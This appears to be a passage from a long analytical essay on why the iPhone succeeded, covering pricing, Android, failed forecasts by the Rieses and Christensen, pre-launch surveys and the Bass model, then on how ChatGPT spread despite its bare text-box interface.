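If that estimate applied to the 2008 price change, halving the price would have raised sales by about a third, far less than the actual increase. But the estimate comes from a period when the phone was already cheap to buy, and people may have been more sensitive to price at $399. Estimates of the iPhone's price elasticity also vary widely, and some are above 3. At an elasticity of 3, halving the price would multiply sales by eight. So we can't tell from these models how much the subsidy contributed.

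The exclusive contract probably reduced American iPhone sales. In Sinkinson's simulations, Verizon could have sold more iPhones than AT&T if neither changed its prices. But AT&T had more to lose, because without the iPhone it would have had to cut its monthly price by $5.69, while Verizon's better network gave it some protection. AT&T would therefore have paid more for exclusivity, and Apple could accept fewer sales in exchange. After France's competition authority ended a similar contract, the carrier Orange cut the price of one iPhone model from €149 to €59.

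Sinkinson's model can't test premise 3 directly. He collected data on GPS, Wi-Fi, memory, screens and cameras, but left them out of his model because they improved at nearly the same time as processor speed. Even with half a million survey responses, he couldn't tell how much buyers valued each feature. He did find that people valued phones more when more apps were available, which supports the view that apps mattered after 2008.

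Jamison and Wang (2021), in *Effects of Components on Ecosystem Value*, compared countries using data from 2003 to 2017. They asked whether subscriptions to mobile broadband, which they define as 3G service, grew faster after the iPhone arrived in a country. They controlled for factors such as income, prices, population density and fixed broadband, and for differences between countries that stayed the same over time.

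By one estimate, subscriptions rose by about 4.5 per 100 people each year without the iPhone, and by about 6 more with it. That extra growth was nearly 60% of the total rise of 10.5. In rich countries the effect was much smaller, adding 3.7 to a yearly rise of 14.4.

Those estimates deserve a lot of caution. Of the 57 introductions Jamison and Wang list, 49 were in 2008 or 2009, which left few countries without the iPhone to compare with those that had it. After 2011 there were none, and the estimate for a world without the iPhone is a projection from then on. Carriers may also have brought the phone to countries where 3G was about to grow anyway. In a further test that accounted for the previous year's subscriptions, the effect in rich countries was no longer statistically significant. Jamison and Wang say they don't claim to demonstrate causation, and they couldn't separate the iPhone's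 effect from that of the Android phones that followed it.

### How much of the spread was Android

Android is Google's operating system for phones, which many manufacturers use. T-Mobile sold the first Android phone in late 2008, and the first very successful one, Motorola's Droid, came out in October 2009. Sinkinson's survey data show how quickly Americans adopted Android. The table gives the share of adults who owned each kind of smartphone, excluding phones supplied by employers.

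| | November 2008 | December 2010 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 1.8% | 6.9% | 5.1 |
| Android | 0.1% | 7.8% | 7.7 |
| BlackBerry | 2.9% | 6.9% | 4.0 |
| All smartphones | 8% | 24% | 16 |

The iPhone accounted for about a third of the increase in smartphone ownership, and Android for about half. Ownership also rose among adults on low incomes, from 3.8% to 19.3%. Carriers were giving away some older Android and BlackBerry phones with a contract.

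The Pew Research Center found that 35% of American adults owned a smartphone in 2011 and 91% in 2024. The GSMA, a trade body for mobile carriers, estimated in 2023 that 54% of the world's population owned one. These figures don't measure how much people used their phones.

The iPhone's direct share was smaller worldwide. Jamison and Wang report that Apple supplied 15% of smartphone operating systems in 2016 and Android nearly all the rest. They also report that smartphone sales rose from 120 million in 2007 to 1.5 billion in 2016 (they label these figures as dollars, but the figures match the number of phones sold). Most people who have ever owned a smartphone have probably never owned an iPhone.

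Apple can still claim some credit for Android phones, which largely imitated the iPhone. Without it, they might have arrived later or kept physical keyboards for longer. AT&T's exclusive contract for the iPhone may also have helped Android phones, since Verizon needed something else to sell. Sinkinson estimates that Android manufacturers earned about $1.4 billion more over the 26 months than they would have if every major carrier had sold the iPhone.

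The spread of Android suggests that neither Apple's brand nor a merger with the iPod was necessary for mass adoption. Like the iPhone, Android phones had a large touchscreen, access to the ordinary web and an app store. They lacked the iPod's software but could still play music, and many cost less than the iPhone.

### Whether integration caused the success

The strongest evidence for premise 3, that combining existing technologies made the iPhone succeed, comes from its first year, when Apple sold 6.1 million iPhones without an App Store, at prices of at least $399 in the United States. But the Treo had combined much the same functions and sold far fewer. The iPhone's better controls and browser can explain why it sold more.

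Even 6.1 million phones was only about half a per cent of the more than one billion sold each year. In fiscal 2012, Apple sold 20 times as many iPhones as that 6.1 million. By then it had made the phone faster and cheaper to buy, opened it to other companies' software and started selling it in many more places. Apple also kept combining existing technologies, adding functions such as GPS and video recording to later models, but this was only one of many changes.

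The iPhone replaced other devices, and people clearly liked carrying one device instead of several. Apple's iPod sales fell from 54.8 million in fiscal 2008 to 35.2 million in 2012, and camera shipments fell from 101 million when the iPhone appeared to 24 million in 2016, according to Jamison and Wang. But the fall in iPod sales doesn't show why people bought the iPhone, because anyone who bought a smartphone for the web or for apps would also stop needing an iPod. The fall also came a little late to support premise 3. iPod sales still grew 6% in fiscal 2008, though the iPhone was probably too new to affect them much.

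Merging devices probably helped, and may even have been necessary, because few people would have carried a separate $399 web browser along with their phone. The causes may also have reinforced one another. A good browser is more useful in a device that people already carry for calls, so we can't assign each cause a fixed share of the sales. But premise 3 is mostly wrong as an explanation of why the iPhone succeeded where the Treo didn't, or why its sales grew 20-fold. Usable controls and access to the ordinary web better explain the first year, while apps, a lower upfront price and wider distribution better explain the later growth.

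## What forecasters and surveys said about the iPhone in 2007

These causes were much harder to see before the iPhone went on sale. In June 2007 Gene Munster, an analyst at the investment bank Piper Jaffray, recommended Apple's shares and stressed that a combined iPod and phone would attract people beyond ordinary phone customers, according to Fortune (2017). The marketing consultants Al and Laura Ries predicted that the iPhone would fail because it combined devices.

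Munster was right, but one correct forecast doesn't show that his reasoning was sound. The wrong forecasts are more useful to study because the people who made them applied general theories that someone could also apply to AI products.

### The theory that combined devices fail

Al Ries and his daughter Laura believed that product categories split over time and rarely merge. They called the splitting "divergence" and compared it to Darwin's account of how new species form. Ries (2004) gives the example of the telephone, which led to cordless, car, mobile and satellite phones but didn't combine with another product.

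They expected this mainly because a combined device has to compromise, doing many jobs but none of them very well, and because separate products can suit different groups of customers. In a column that Jenkins (2006) quotes in *Convergence and Divergence*, they argued that people watch television passively but use the internet actively, so a device for both would satisfy neither group.

In *iPhone predictions* (April 2007), Laura Ries applied the theory to Apple's phone. She pointed out that people had once expected the television and the computer to merge, but televisions had become huge while computers had shrunk into laptops. She thought portable devices would separate in the same way, with smaller phones, perhaps bigger BlackBerrys, and different music players for home and travel. She expected Apple's fans to buy the iPhone at first, but predicted that it would not succeed in the long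 term. She said she would buy an iPhone for the marketing writer Seth Godin if she was wrong. Godin had forecast sales of 2 million in 2007, which turned out to be too low. In June she wrote that the iPhone was likely to be "the biggest flop of the 21st century", as Gruber later quoted. The same month, Al Ries published a column in Advertising Age called "Why the iPhone Will Fail".

The Rieses had some evidence. Laura Ries named the ROKR and the N-Gage as failed combinations, and both had disappointed. But she and her father chose their examples selectively. The column Birchtree quotes lists the digital camera, the GPS navigator and the wireless email device as successful specialised products, and claims that few combined devices had been big successes. Yet in a 2007 survey of phone owners with internet access in 21 markets, 76% had a camera phone. Laura Ries later suggested that many people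 bought camera phones only because every phone on sale had a camera. She may be partly right, but that would mean a combined product can spread even if few people ask for the combination.

She also overlooked an exception in her own evidence. *Convergence finally questioned* quoted a Wall Street Journal article by Jason Fry, who wrote that multipurpose devices are usually worth the compromise only when space is limited. People carry a Swiss Army knife because it's easier than carrying a good corkscrew and a set of screwdrivers. A pocket has very little space, while a living room usually has enough for both a television and a computer, so the failure to merge those two was weak evidence about devices people carry.

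### How the Rieses explained the iPhone's success

In *iPhone 3G* (July 2008), Laura Ries looked back at her predictions about the iPhone. She admitted that early sales had been better than she expected and that she had underestimated how badly people wanted a new phone brand. She classed the first iPhone as a combination of existing functions, but the iPhone 3G as an example of divergence, because GPS and a faster connection made it a new kind of device. She still considered the iPhone a niche product.

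Ries' *Apple's iPad* (2010) goes further and counts all smartphones, including every iPhone, as divergence. It argues that mobile phones had split from one type into two. Planninga from Nanninga's *Divergence or Convergence* (2010), by a blogger who admired Al Ries, had reached a similar view a few months earlier. It defends the theory but faults how Ries applied it.

This defence makes the theory nearly useless for forecasting. The iPhone 3G did everything the first iPhone did and added GPS, so by the original definition it was more of a combined device. The 2010 article also says that a car with a radio isn't an example of convergence, since cars and radios are still separate categories. By that test, we can't tell whether a product is a true combination until we see whether the older categories survive, and by then we already know how it sold.

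The same article made a new prediction that smartphones were highly unlikely to replace ordinary cellphones. By 2024, 91% of American adults owned a smartphone.

Henry Jenkins, a media scholar, had suggested a more sensible view in 2006, that merging and splitting are two parts of the same process. The phone absorbed the music player and the camera, while tablets and smartwatches became new categories. But if both happen all the time, a general rule about whether combined devices succeed or fail doesn't help much in predicting how a particular product will do.

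### Christensen's prediction

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, had a more careful argument. He was known for his theory of disruptive innovation, which explains how small newcomers can defeat large, well-run companies. Christensen, Raynor and McDonald (2015), in *What Is Disruptive Innovation?*, distinguish two kinds of product:

- **A disruptive innovation** starts with customers whom the established companies neglect, either because those customers want something cheap or because they previously bought nothing. Most existing customers think the product is worse than what they have. It then improves until they switch to it.
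- **A sustaining innovation** makes a good product better for existing customers. Established companies want to keep those customers, so they fight back, and a newcomer usually loses.

An interviewer asked Christensen about the iPhone shortly before its launch. His answer, reprinted by jeremy (2007), in *Clayton Christensen's Innovator's Dilemma says iPhone will fail*, has three steps:

1. The iPhone is a sustaining innovation compared with Nokia's phones, because Apple is building a better phone.
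2. The existing phone makers therefore have a strong motive to beat it.
3. History suggests that a newcomer in this position has a limited chance of success.

Christensen based his forecast on how similar products had fared. He gave no percentage in the interview, but according to the 2015 article, only 6% of newcomers with sustaining products succeeded in his study of the disk drive industry. At that rate, about one such product in 17 would succeed, so the iPhone's success alone doesn't refute his forecast. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, was more categorical, saying there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant share of the market.

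Disk drives may have been a bad reference class, though. Drive makers sold largely to computer companies, while Apple was selling to the public. The technology writer Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Obsoletive* that cheap products disrupt markets much more readily where the buyers are businesses.

The forecast's second step was its weakest, because Nokia and BlackBerry had every reason to beat the iPhone but weren't necessarily able to. In The Conversation's *Why Apple and its iPhone confound disruption theorists*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the iPhone joined traditional components in a new architecture, as Henderson and Clark had described. To copy it, a phone maker had to start again with new teams, and established firms rarely want to break up teams that have worked well. Some phone makers dismissed Apple's design as a luxury that used too much power, and others produced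 clumsy imitations.

Forecasters could also expect the iPhone to succeed without considering it disruptive. One analyst who graded new products on a disruption scorecard gave the iPhone a B-minus in January 2007, according to MarketingProfs. He thought it wouldn't do much harm to Nokia or Motorola but still called it a likely hit.

In the same interview, Christensen correctly expected phones to disrupt the iPod. They were still clumsy music players, but they were improving and already good enough for some people. iPod sales did later fall. However, he was thinking of phones that downloaded music from Apple's competitors, and didn't foresee how much of the decline Apple itself would cause.

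### Whether the iPhone was a phone or a computer

Christensen first saw the iPhone as a fancy cell phone and only later realised that it was also disruptive to laptops, according to a New Yorker profile quoted in Elmer-DeWitt's *What the iPhone wrought* (2012). Electronic Design's *Lepore challenges 'The Innovator's Dilemma,' Christensen responds* reports that Christensen gave the same explanation in 2014, after the historian Jill Lepore attacked his theory.

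Horace Dediu, a phone industry analyst, had made this argument in Asymco's *Misdiagnosing Failure* (2010). He wrote that people misjudge the iPhone when they compare it with other phones, a mistake he had made himself. Surveys showed that owners used it more for browsing and apps than for calls, so it was doing a computer's job. Christensen's theory gives opposite forecasts depending on the comparison. Compared with other phones, the iPhone looked better and more expensive, which the theory treats as a bad sign for a newcomer. Compared with personal computers, it looked less powerful, more convenient and often cheaper, which the theory treats as a good sign.

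Dediu was probably right about how people used the phone, and his comparison fits the evidence that browsing mattered in the first year. The idea that the iPhone disrupted computers is more doubtful. Gans objects that the companies it ruined all made phones. The 2010 Ries article notes that worldwide PC shipments had just grown by 10.3%, three years after the launch. The Christensen Institute defends the idea better by arguing that smartphones brought computing to billions of people who couldn't afford a PC. That describes cheap Android phones quite well, but the first iPhone cost at least $399 plus a contract.

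By 2015, Christensen and his colleagues were describing the iPhone of 2007 as a sustaining innovation that probably succeeded at first because it was a better product. They attributed its later growth to disrupting the laptop, after Apple connected app developers with phone users. This account is reasonable because it fits the two stages of the iPhone's sales and keeps the original classification. But it implies that a newcomer can succeed by selling a better phone, which Christensen had thought unlikely.

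*Innovation disrupted by warring gurus*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Irish Times, accuses Christensen of using hindsight to change the question until his theory gave the right answer. The criticism is fair if nobody could have thought of the computer comparison in advance. Dediu wrote three years after the launch and relied on surveys of owners that didn't exist in 2007. He also argued that anyone using his comparison would expect the iPod touch and the iPad, but Apple had already released both when he wrote. Still, Jobs had announced in January 2007 that the phone would run Apple's Mac operating system and load ordinary web pages. A forecaster could therefore have considered both comparisons before launch, but couldn't have known from the announcement which was right.

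Thompson proposed a third theory, almost the reverse of the Rieses', that expensive general-purpose devices regularly make cheaper single-purpose ones obsolete. The PC replaced the typewriter, for example, and the iPhone reduced calls, messages and email to apps. His examples are real, as were the Rieses', but both lists leave out failed products of the kind each theory favors.

### A survey that found little need for one device

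Universal McCann, an advertising and media agency, finished an online survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 54 in 21 markets in July 2007, just after the iPhone's launch. The agency asked whether they liked the idea of having one portable device for all their needs. All respondents had a mobile phone and internet access, and in many of the poorer countries they lived mostly in cities.

Universal McCann's *Anytime, Anyplace* (2007) reports the share of respondents who completely agreed and estimates how many people each national sample represented. The last column of this table is the product of the two.

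| Market | Completely agreed | People represented | Implied number who completely agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 79% | 17.6 million | 13.9 million |
| United States | 31% | 158.3 million | 49.1 million |
| Taiwan | 29% | 12.2 million | 3.5 million |
| Japan | 27% | 64.7 million | 17.5 million |

Universal McCann concluded that people wanted combined devices mainly because they couldn't afford several separate ones. It saw "no real need" for a combined product in the United States, Germany and Japan, where people could afford separate devices.

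That conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. Thirty-one per cent of connected Americans is about 49 million people, more than three times as many as in Mexico, and they had more money to spend. A product can sell extremely well without the approval of most of a country. The percentages also leave out everyone who agreed less strongly. People in some countries are more likely to choose the strongest answer on a survey, so part of the gap between Mexico and Japan may have nothing to do with devices.

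The Japanese result is especially odd because the people who liked the idea of a combined device least already used their phones that way more than anyone else. Calls made up only 24% of phone use in Japan, compared with 65% in the United States, and internet use made up 23%, the highest share in the world. Perhaps the question sounded less exciting to people who already owned such a phone, but agreement with the statement was still a poor guide to what people did.

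Universal McCann also took the number of gadgets people owned as a sign that combined devices hadn't caught on. A quarter of the people surveyed had at least five types of portable device. But these people would also save the most pocket space by merging them. Laura Ries had written in April that most people carried several devices and dreamed of carrying one, but she assumed they wouldn't get their wish because nobody could build a good enough device.

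### Apple's own survey

Apple's researchers and an outside firm, Doxus, surveyed American phone users online from May 17 to 21, 2007, six weeks before the iPhone's launch. The results, in Apple's *Pre-iPhone Launch US Mobile Phone Market Study* (2007), were confidential until they became evidence in the lawsuit between Apple and Samsung.

The study defined the market as people over 14 who used a mobile phone at least twice a week, had a say in which phone they bought and could give some idea of when they would get a new one. Of these people:

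- 60% had heard of the iPhone
- 24% would consider buying one
- 12% were very or somewhat likely to buy one
- 9% were likely to buy one at the planned prices of $499 and $599

Other surveys got broadly similar results. In one for the research firm IDC, 10% of respondents were interested in an iPhone at full price with a two-year contract, according to InternetNews' *Apple’s iPhone Conundrum* (2007). But the wording could make a big difference. TechRadar reported that 77% of American phone owners knew about the iPhone and 6% planned to buy one. *Apple on target for slice of the mobile pie* (2007), apparently describing the same survey, reported that about a fifth were likely to buy one within a year.

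Apple's survey was probably too optimistic about the iPhone's first year. If the market it studied was 150 million people, which is only an assumption, the 9% who were likely to buy would be 13.5 million people. Of those, 79% planned to buy within a year, which gives about 10.7 million sales in the United States alone. Apple actually sold 6.1 million worldwide in roughly the first year. People commonly say they will buy more than they do. The survey also gave no indication of the 125 million phones Apple sold in fiscal 2012.

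The survey was better at identifying obstacles. Cost kept 29% of the market from considering an iPhone, and problems with carriers, such as having to switch to AT&T, put off 21%. Most people who were likely to buy one, but not at the planned prices, would have been more interested if it cost less than $300. Apple removed both obstacles by lowering the price to $199 in 2008 and later making deals with other carriers.

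Apple also asked likely buyers which features or reasons mattered most to them, and they could choose several. Appearance and design came first. The combination of phone, iPod and internet in one device came second, and a favourable opinion of Apple came third. The next seven were close together:

| Rank | Reason | Share of likely buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | iPod and music playing | 58% |
| 5 | Widescreen display | 57% |
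| 6 | Easy to use | 54% |
| 7 | Touch controls | 52% |
| 8 | Built-in Wi-Fi | 50% |
| 9 | Web capabilities, such as Google Maps | 49% |
| 10 | Wanting the newest cool model | 48% |

This is some of the best direct evidence for premise 3, since it comes from likely buyers before anyone knew how the phone would sell. They evidently cared about having the functions in one device. But none of them had used an iPhone yet, and Apple's website was one of their main sources of information. Apple was advertising the phone as three products in one, so some may just have repeated that. They also couldn't know how well the browser or the keyboard worked, which might explain why web use ranked only ninth even though iPhone owners later browsed so much.

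Among likely buyers who already owned an iPod, 68% expected to use the iPhone in addition to it, and only 26% expected to replace it. About two-thirds of likely buyers owned an iPod, so around one in six of all likely buyers planned to replace one. Laura Ries cited a 2008 survey of iPhone 3G buyers in which 51% said they would still use an iPod. She took this as a sign that merging devices wasn't the main attraction.

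I think she's half right if "merging" means carrying fewer devices. But people could value music on their phone without throwing away an iPod that held far more songs. Many of them later stopped buying iPods, so their plans in 2007 are weak evidence of what they did once phones had more storage.

### Experiments on combined and dedicated products

Experiments can separate the effect of combining functions from everything else about the iPhone. *Technology Convergence* (Han, Chung and Sohn, 2009) reports four experiments in which people chose between converged products, such as camera phones, and dedicated products that do one job. People overwhelmingly chose the converged product when the technology performed poorly, but preferred the dedicated one when it performed well.

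An earlier version, *Consumer Preferences for High-Tech Product Forms* (2005), suggests this happens because people have a separate minimum standard for each type of product. Suppose someone accepts a 2-megapixel camera in a phone but wants at least 6 megapixels from a dedicated camera. If both products offer 3 megapixels, only the phone is acceptable, but if both offer 8, either is acceptable and the buyer may choose the dedicated camera.

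In these experiments, poor performance helped the combined product. That seems to contradict the "good enough" reply that combined devices fail when they do their jobs badly. Both can be true if what matters is the gap in performance between the products on sale. The ROKR, for example, had to compete with the iPod nano.

As the technology improved, however, people moved away from dedicated cameras and music players, whereas the experiments implied that they would return to them. One possible reason is that a choice in an experiment lasts a few minutes, while someone who buys a second device has to charge it and carry it every day. Phones also gained features that dedicated cameras lacked, such as a quick way to send pictures.

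Han and colleagues also found that announcing a better future product could change which type of product people preferred. Apple announced the iPhone almost six months before it went on sale, and in Apple's own survey, 45% of likely buyers had put off getting a new phone to wait for it.

Tripat Gill's *Convergent Products* (2008) distinguishes useful products from enjoyable ones and examines whether an added function should serve the same kind of goal as the original product. A later study by Gill and Lei suggests that the answer depends on quality. According to the review in Han, Chung and Sohn (2018), *What's in a name?*, additions with a similar purpose worked better for low-quality products, and additions with a different purpose worked better for high-quality ones. The iPhone fits this finding because it added an enjoyable function, the iPod, to a useful product, the phone, and Apple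 had a reputation for quality. But findings in this field conflict, and Eaton wrote a dissertation partly to reconcile them.

Across four studies in the 2018 paper, people valued a product less when its label referred to its separate functions, such as "smartphone", than when the label was general, such as "multifunctional device". Labels that referred to separate functions also made people more willing to upgrade. The first study used 68 students in Singapore and a smartwatch, so its result may not apply more widely. If it does, Jobs's list of three products may have been a less persuasive pitch than people assume.

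The same paper reviews evidence that people usually judge an unfamiliar product by a single category they already know. They might think of the first digital cameras as cameras or as scanners, but rarely as both. Forecasters in 2007 judged the iPhone in much the same way.

Adding functions can also make a product harder to use. The marketing researchers Debora Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust called this problem "feature fatigue" in 2005. In their experiments, people choosing a product tended to want many features, but after using it they cared more about how easy it was to use. *Investigation of "Paradox of Technology" in Service Convergence* (2009) describes a similar conflict in telematics, the information services built into cars, where extra functions make the service more useful but harder to learn.

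Surveys taken before a launch may therefore overrate products with long feature lists. The Simon and the N-Gage had impressive lists too. The iPhone's controls also mattered more once people owned it than a survey in May 2007 could show.

### The Bass model

Companies often forecast a new product's sales by assuming that it will spread like an earlier one. The usual tool is a model that Frank Bass, an American marketing professor, published in 1969. In its simplest yearly form, the number of new buyers in year *t* is:

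**n(t) = [p + q × N(t−1) ÷ m] × [m − N(t−1)]**

Here *m* is the number of people who will ever buy the product, and N(t−1) is the number who had bought it by the end of the previous year. The second bracket is the number who might still buy, and the first is the share of them who buy this year. Part of that share, *p*, doesn't depend on other buyers and might reflect advertising, for example. The other part grows as more people own the product, because others see it or hear about it, and *q* measures the strength of that influence.

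A forecaster can't measure *p* and *q* for a product that isn't on sale, so they borrow the values from older products. Commonly quoted averages are *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With a market of 100 million people, the first three years look like this:

1. Nobody owns the product yet, so 0.03 × 100 million = 3.0 million people buy it.
2. Three per cent of the market now owns it. The share of the rest who buy is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.03 = 0.0414, and 0.0414 × 97 million = 4.0 million.
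3. About 7.0 million people own it. The share is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.070 = 0.0567, and 0.0567 × 93.0 million = 5.3 million.

The total after three years is 12.3 million, or about 12% of the market.

The model doesn't specify *m*, and the choice of reference class matters most when the forecaster estimates it. Jobs's sales figures for 2006 provide three rough candidates for *m*. The number of devices sold in a year isn't the number of people who might ever buy one, but it is close enough to illustrate the problem.

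| What the iPhone is compared with | Market size (*m*) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 players | 135 million | 4.1 million | 5.4 million | 7.1 million | 16.6 million |
| Personal computers | 209 million | 6.3 million | 8.4 million | 11.0 million | 25.7 million |
| Mobile phones | 1 billion | 30.0 million | 40.2 million | 52.7 million | 122.8 million |

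All three forecasts use the same formula and the same *p* and *q*, but the highest is more than seven times the lowest because they assume different markets. A forecaster who chose the wrong market could therefore be wrong by a factor of seven, even with a good estimate of *q*. Raising *q* from 0.38 to 0.50 would add only about 10% to each three-year total, because the product has few early owners for others to imitate. Doubling *p* would nearly double the totals.

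In Dediu's comparison, treating the iPhone as a computer rather than a phone makes success more likely under Christensen's theory, but in this table it makes the market much smaller. A forecaster who calls the iPhone a computer therefore also has to say what that implies for its chance of success, its price or the number of possible buyers.

### How accurate these comparisons are

The iPhone's sales are one test of the borrowed averages, *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38. With these values, fifth-year sales should be about 2.8 times first-year sales, whatever the size of the market. Apple's iPhone sales in fiscal 2012 were almost 11 times those in fiscal 2008. This comparison overstates the model's error a little, because the model counts only each person's first purchase, while Apple's figures include people replacing an old iPhone. But the model also assumes that *m* stays fixed, and Apple kept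 enlarging its market, so even a forecaster with perfect values of *p* and *q* for 2007 would have missed that growth.

Christensen's theory has had some wider testing. Dediu quotes a report on work by a researcher named Thurston, whose model based on the theory was wrong 15% of the time. Thurston counted the iPhone among the errors. Whether a 15% error rate is good depends on how many of the products failed. If 90% of new products fail, someone who predicts failure every time is wrong only 10% of the time, but can't tell which products will succeed. Christensen and colleagues claim that tests show their theory makes predictions significantly more accurate. Judging that claim would require a likelihood ratio, which compares how often the theory predicts success for products that succeed with how often it does so for products that fail.

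A forecaster in 2007 could have combined several comparisons instead of relying on one. With invented weights of 50% for MP3 players, 30% for computers and 20% for phones, the average three-year forecast would be about 41 million iPhones. The range, from 17 million to 123 million, is more informative than the average. Apple had sold about 74 million by September 2010, a little over three years after the launch. The range is very wide, but it includes the actual figure, and an investor could have seen from it that "no chance" was far too confident.

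## ChatGPT: wide adoption of a product that does not show what it can do

The Rieses doubted the iPhone because it combined too many functions, whereas designers worried that newcomers to ChatGPT couldn't see what its functions were. OpenAI released the chatbot on November 30, 2022 as a free "research preview", and its main control was an empty text box. Four years later, it has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). ChatGPT is therefore a good test of the claim that a product won't spread if its affordances are unclear, meaning that a new user can't tell what it can be used for from a look or a brief try.

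### The case against the text box

Amelia Wattenberger, a designer and developer, argues in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that a good tool makes it clear how people should and shouldn't use it. Gloves are shaped like hands, and their material suggests whether they protect against blades or chemicals. ChatGPT's text box, by contrast, looks the same as a search box, a login form or a credit card field.

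The user also has to work out how to ask. Wattenberger analyzes a typical prompt (the text a user sends to the system) for getting ChatGPT to interpret dreams. It specifies the role the system should play, what it should do with each dream, what it should leave out and what kind of information the user wants. A designer could have built all of this context into buttons or sliders, but with a plain text box, each user has to learn what to include.

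Users also have trouble knowing when the system has failed. The technology analyst Benedict Evans gives an example in *Building AI products*. He had just spent an hour applying for an Indian visa, so he knew what the form required when he asked ChatGPT about it. Most of the points in the answer were partly or completely wrong. Evans concedes that the test was unfair, because he had asked for the kind of precise fact that the model couldn't reliably supply, but nothing in the product had warned him of this. Users can at least infer from Google's list of ten links that the answer is probably in one of them, while ChatGPT gave Evans a single fluent answer that looked certain.

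Wattenberger also complains that it is hard to see what ChatGPT has changed in a text. She asked it to improve a paragraph of Thoreau's *Walden* and then to make the language more active. To find the changes, she had to scroll back and forth and compare the versions line by line.

Evans thought most successful products would avoid the open prompt box. A company could build a tool for one narrow job, with controls that show users what to ask, or it could hide the model inside other software so the user never sees a prompt. He compared language models to electric motors, which are useful for almost everything but which people buy inside drills and washing machines. He allowed that language models might be an exception.

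At launch, OpenAI put three example prompts above the text box, along with short lists of capabilities and limitations, including a warning about incorrect answers. This gave users a little more guidance than these criticisms suggest, but three examples can't show much of what a general-purpose system does.

### An early study of how beginners write prompts

The best-known early evidence for the objection is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues. They asked ten people who weren't AI experts to improve a chatbot that talks a cook through a recipe. The participants wrote instructions for the chatbot in ordinary English and used a tool from the researchers to test each change on several conversations.

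The participants mostly experimented haphazardly. They tended to conclude from one success that an instruction worked, or to abandon it after one failure. They also treated the model much like a person. They preferred telling it what to do over showing it examples of good replies, even though examples often work well with language models.

These findings are now mainly of historical interest. The participants used GPT-3, an older OpenAI model that was much worse at following instructions than current ones. Their task was also harder than most people's, because they were designing a chatbot for other people to use. A person who wants a recipe for dinner needs only one good answer and can ask again if the first is bad. The study is evidence that beginners write poor prompts, but not that poor prompts would discourage them from using a chatbot.

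### How many people use ChatGPT

A weekly active user is someone who sent at least one message in seven days. The early figures in the table below come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI and had access to its records. The later figures are also OpenAI's, as reported by Faisal and in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

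| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 5, 2022 | Over 1 million | Registered users |
| November 2023 | Over 100 million | Weekly users who logged in |
| November 2024 | Almost 350 million | Weekly users who logged in |
| July 2025 | Over 700 million | All weekly users, including those without an account |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million | Weekly users |
| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Active users |
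| December 2026 | About 1.2 billion | Weekly users |

These figures somewhat overstate the number of people. One person may have two accounts, and OpenAI uses browser cookies to count people who don't log in, so someone who uses ChatGPT logged out on both a phone and a laptop counts twice. Chatterji and colleagues put 700 million at nearly 10% of the world's adults. On the same basis, 1.2 billion is about 17%.

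ChatGPT took three years and eight months to reach a billion weekly users. BNN Bloomberg's report says Facebook took six years to reach a billion, but The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. The longer figure is right if counting starts at Facebook's Harvard launch in February 2004. Facebook also counted monthly users, which made a billion easier to reach. OpenAI had aimed for a billion by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but missed that date by seven months.

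Surveys avoid double-counting, although they rely on what people remember and are willing to report. Chatterji and colleagues cite one by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which found that 28% of American adults used ChatGPT in late 2024. The Pew Research Center found in early 2025 that 34% had used it at some point.

Bick et al.'s *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) also compares generative AI as a whole with earlier technologies. Nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. About 20% used the internet two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic, and about 20% used a PC three years after IBM introduced its first. Smartphones also spread more slowly than generative AI. In 2011, four years after the iPhone went on sale, 35% of American adults owned a smartphone.

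Comparing ChatGPT's adoption speed with that of PCs and smartphones favors ChatGPT. Early PCs cost thousands of dollars, and smartphones came with a monthly bill. ChatGPT was free, and people already owned its most important complements, computers and phones. A fairer comparison would be with other free services that started after most people were online. Facebook fits only partly, because far fewer people were online when it started in 2004. ChatGPT grew very fast, but its speed alone doesn't show that people found it easier to understand than a PC.

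### What people use it for

Chatterji and colleagues used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, so that no person had to read them. They gave the model each message with up to ten earlier ones from the same conversation, because a request like "10 more" makes no sense alone. They checked the model's classifications against human judgements on a separate set of public conversations.

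Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up about 77% of messages. "Practical guidance" means advice tailored to the user, such as a marathon training plan, while "seeking information" covers facts that are the same for everybody, such as the qualifying times for the Boston Marathon. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

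OpenAI has since published data up to September 2026. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only plans that individuals manage, so it leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files and found these changes:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
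| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help (programming, maths and data analysis) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |

People can use ChatGPT more for a task even as that task's share of messages falls. In the earlier study, writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in a year, while total messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day. Multiplying each share by its total suggests that daily writing requests nearly quadrupled.

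Outside researchers have found a similar change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same main title as OpenAI's paper but uses conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing and technical help dominated early use. By 2025, guidance and information had overtaken them. In Brazil, writing's share briefly exceeded 40% and then fell sharply.

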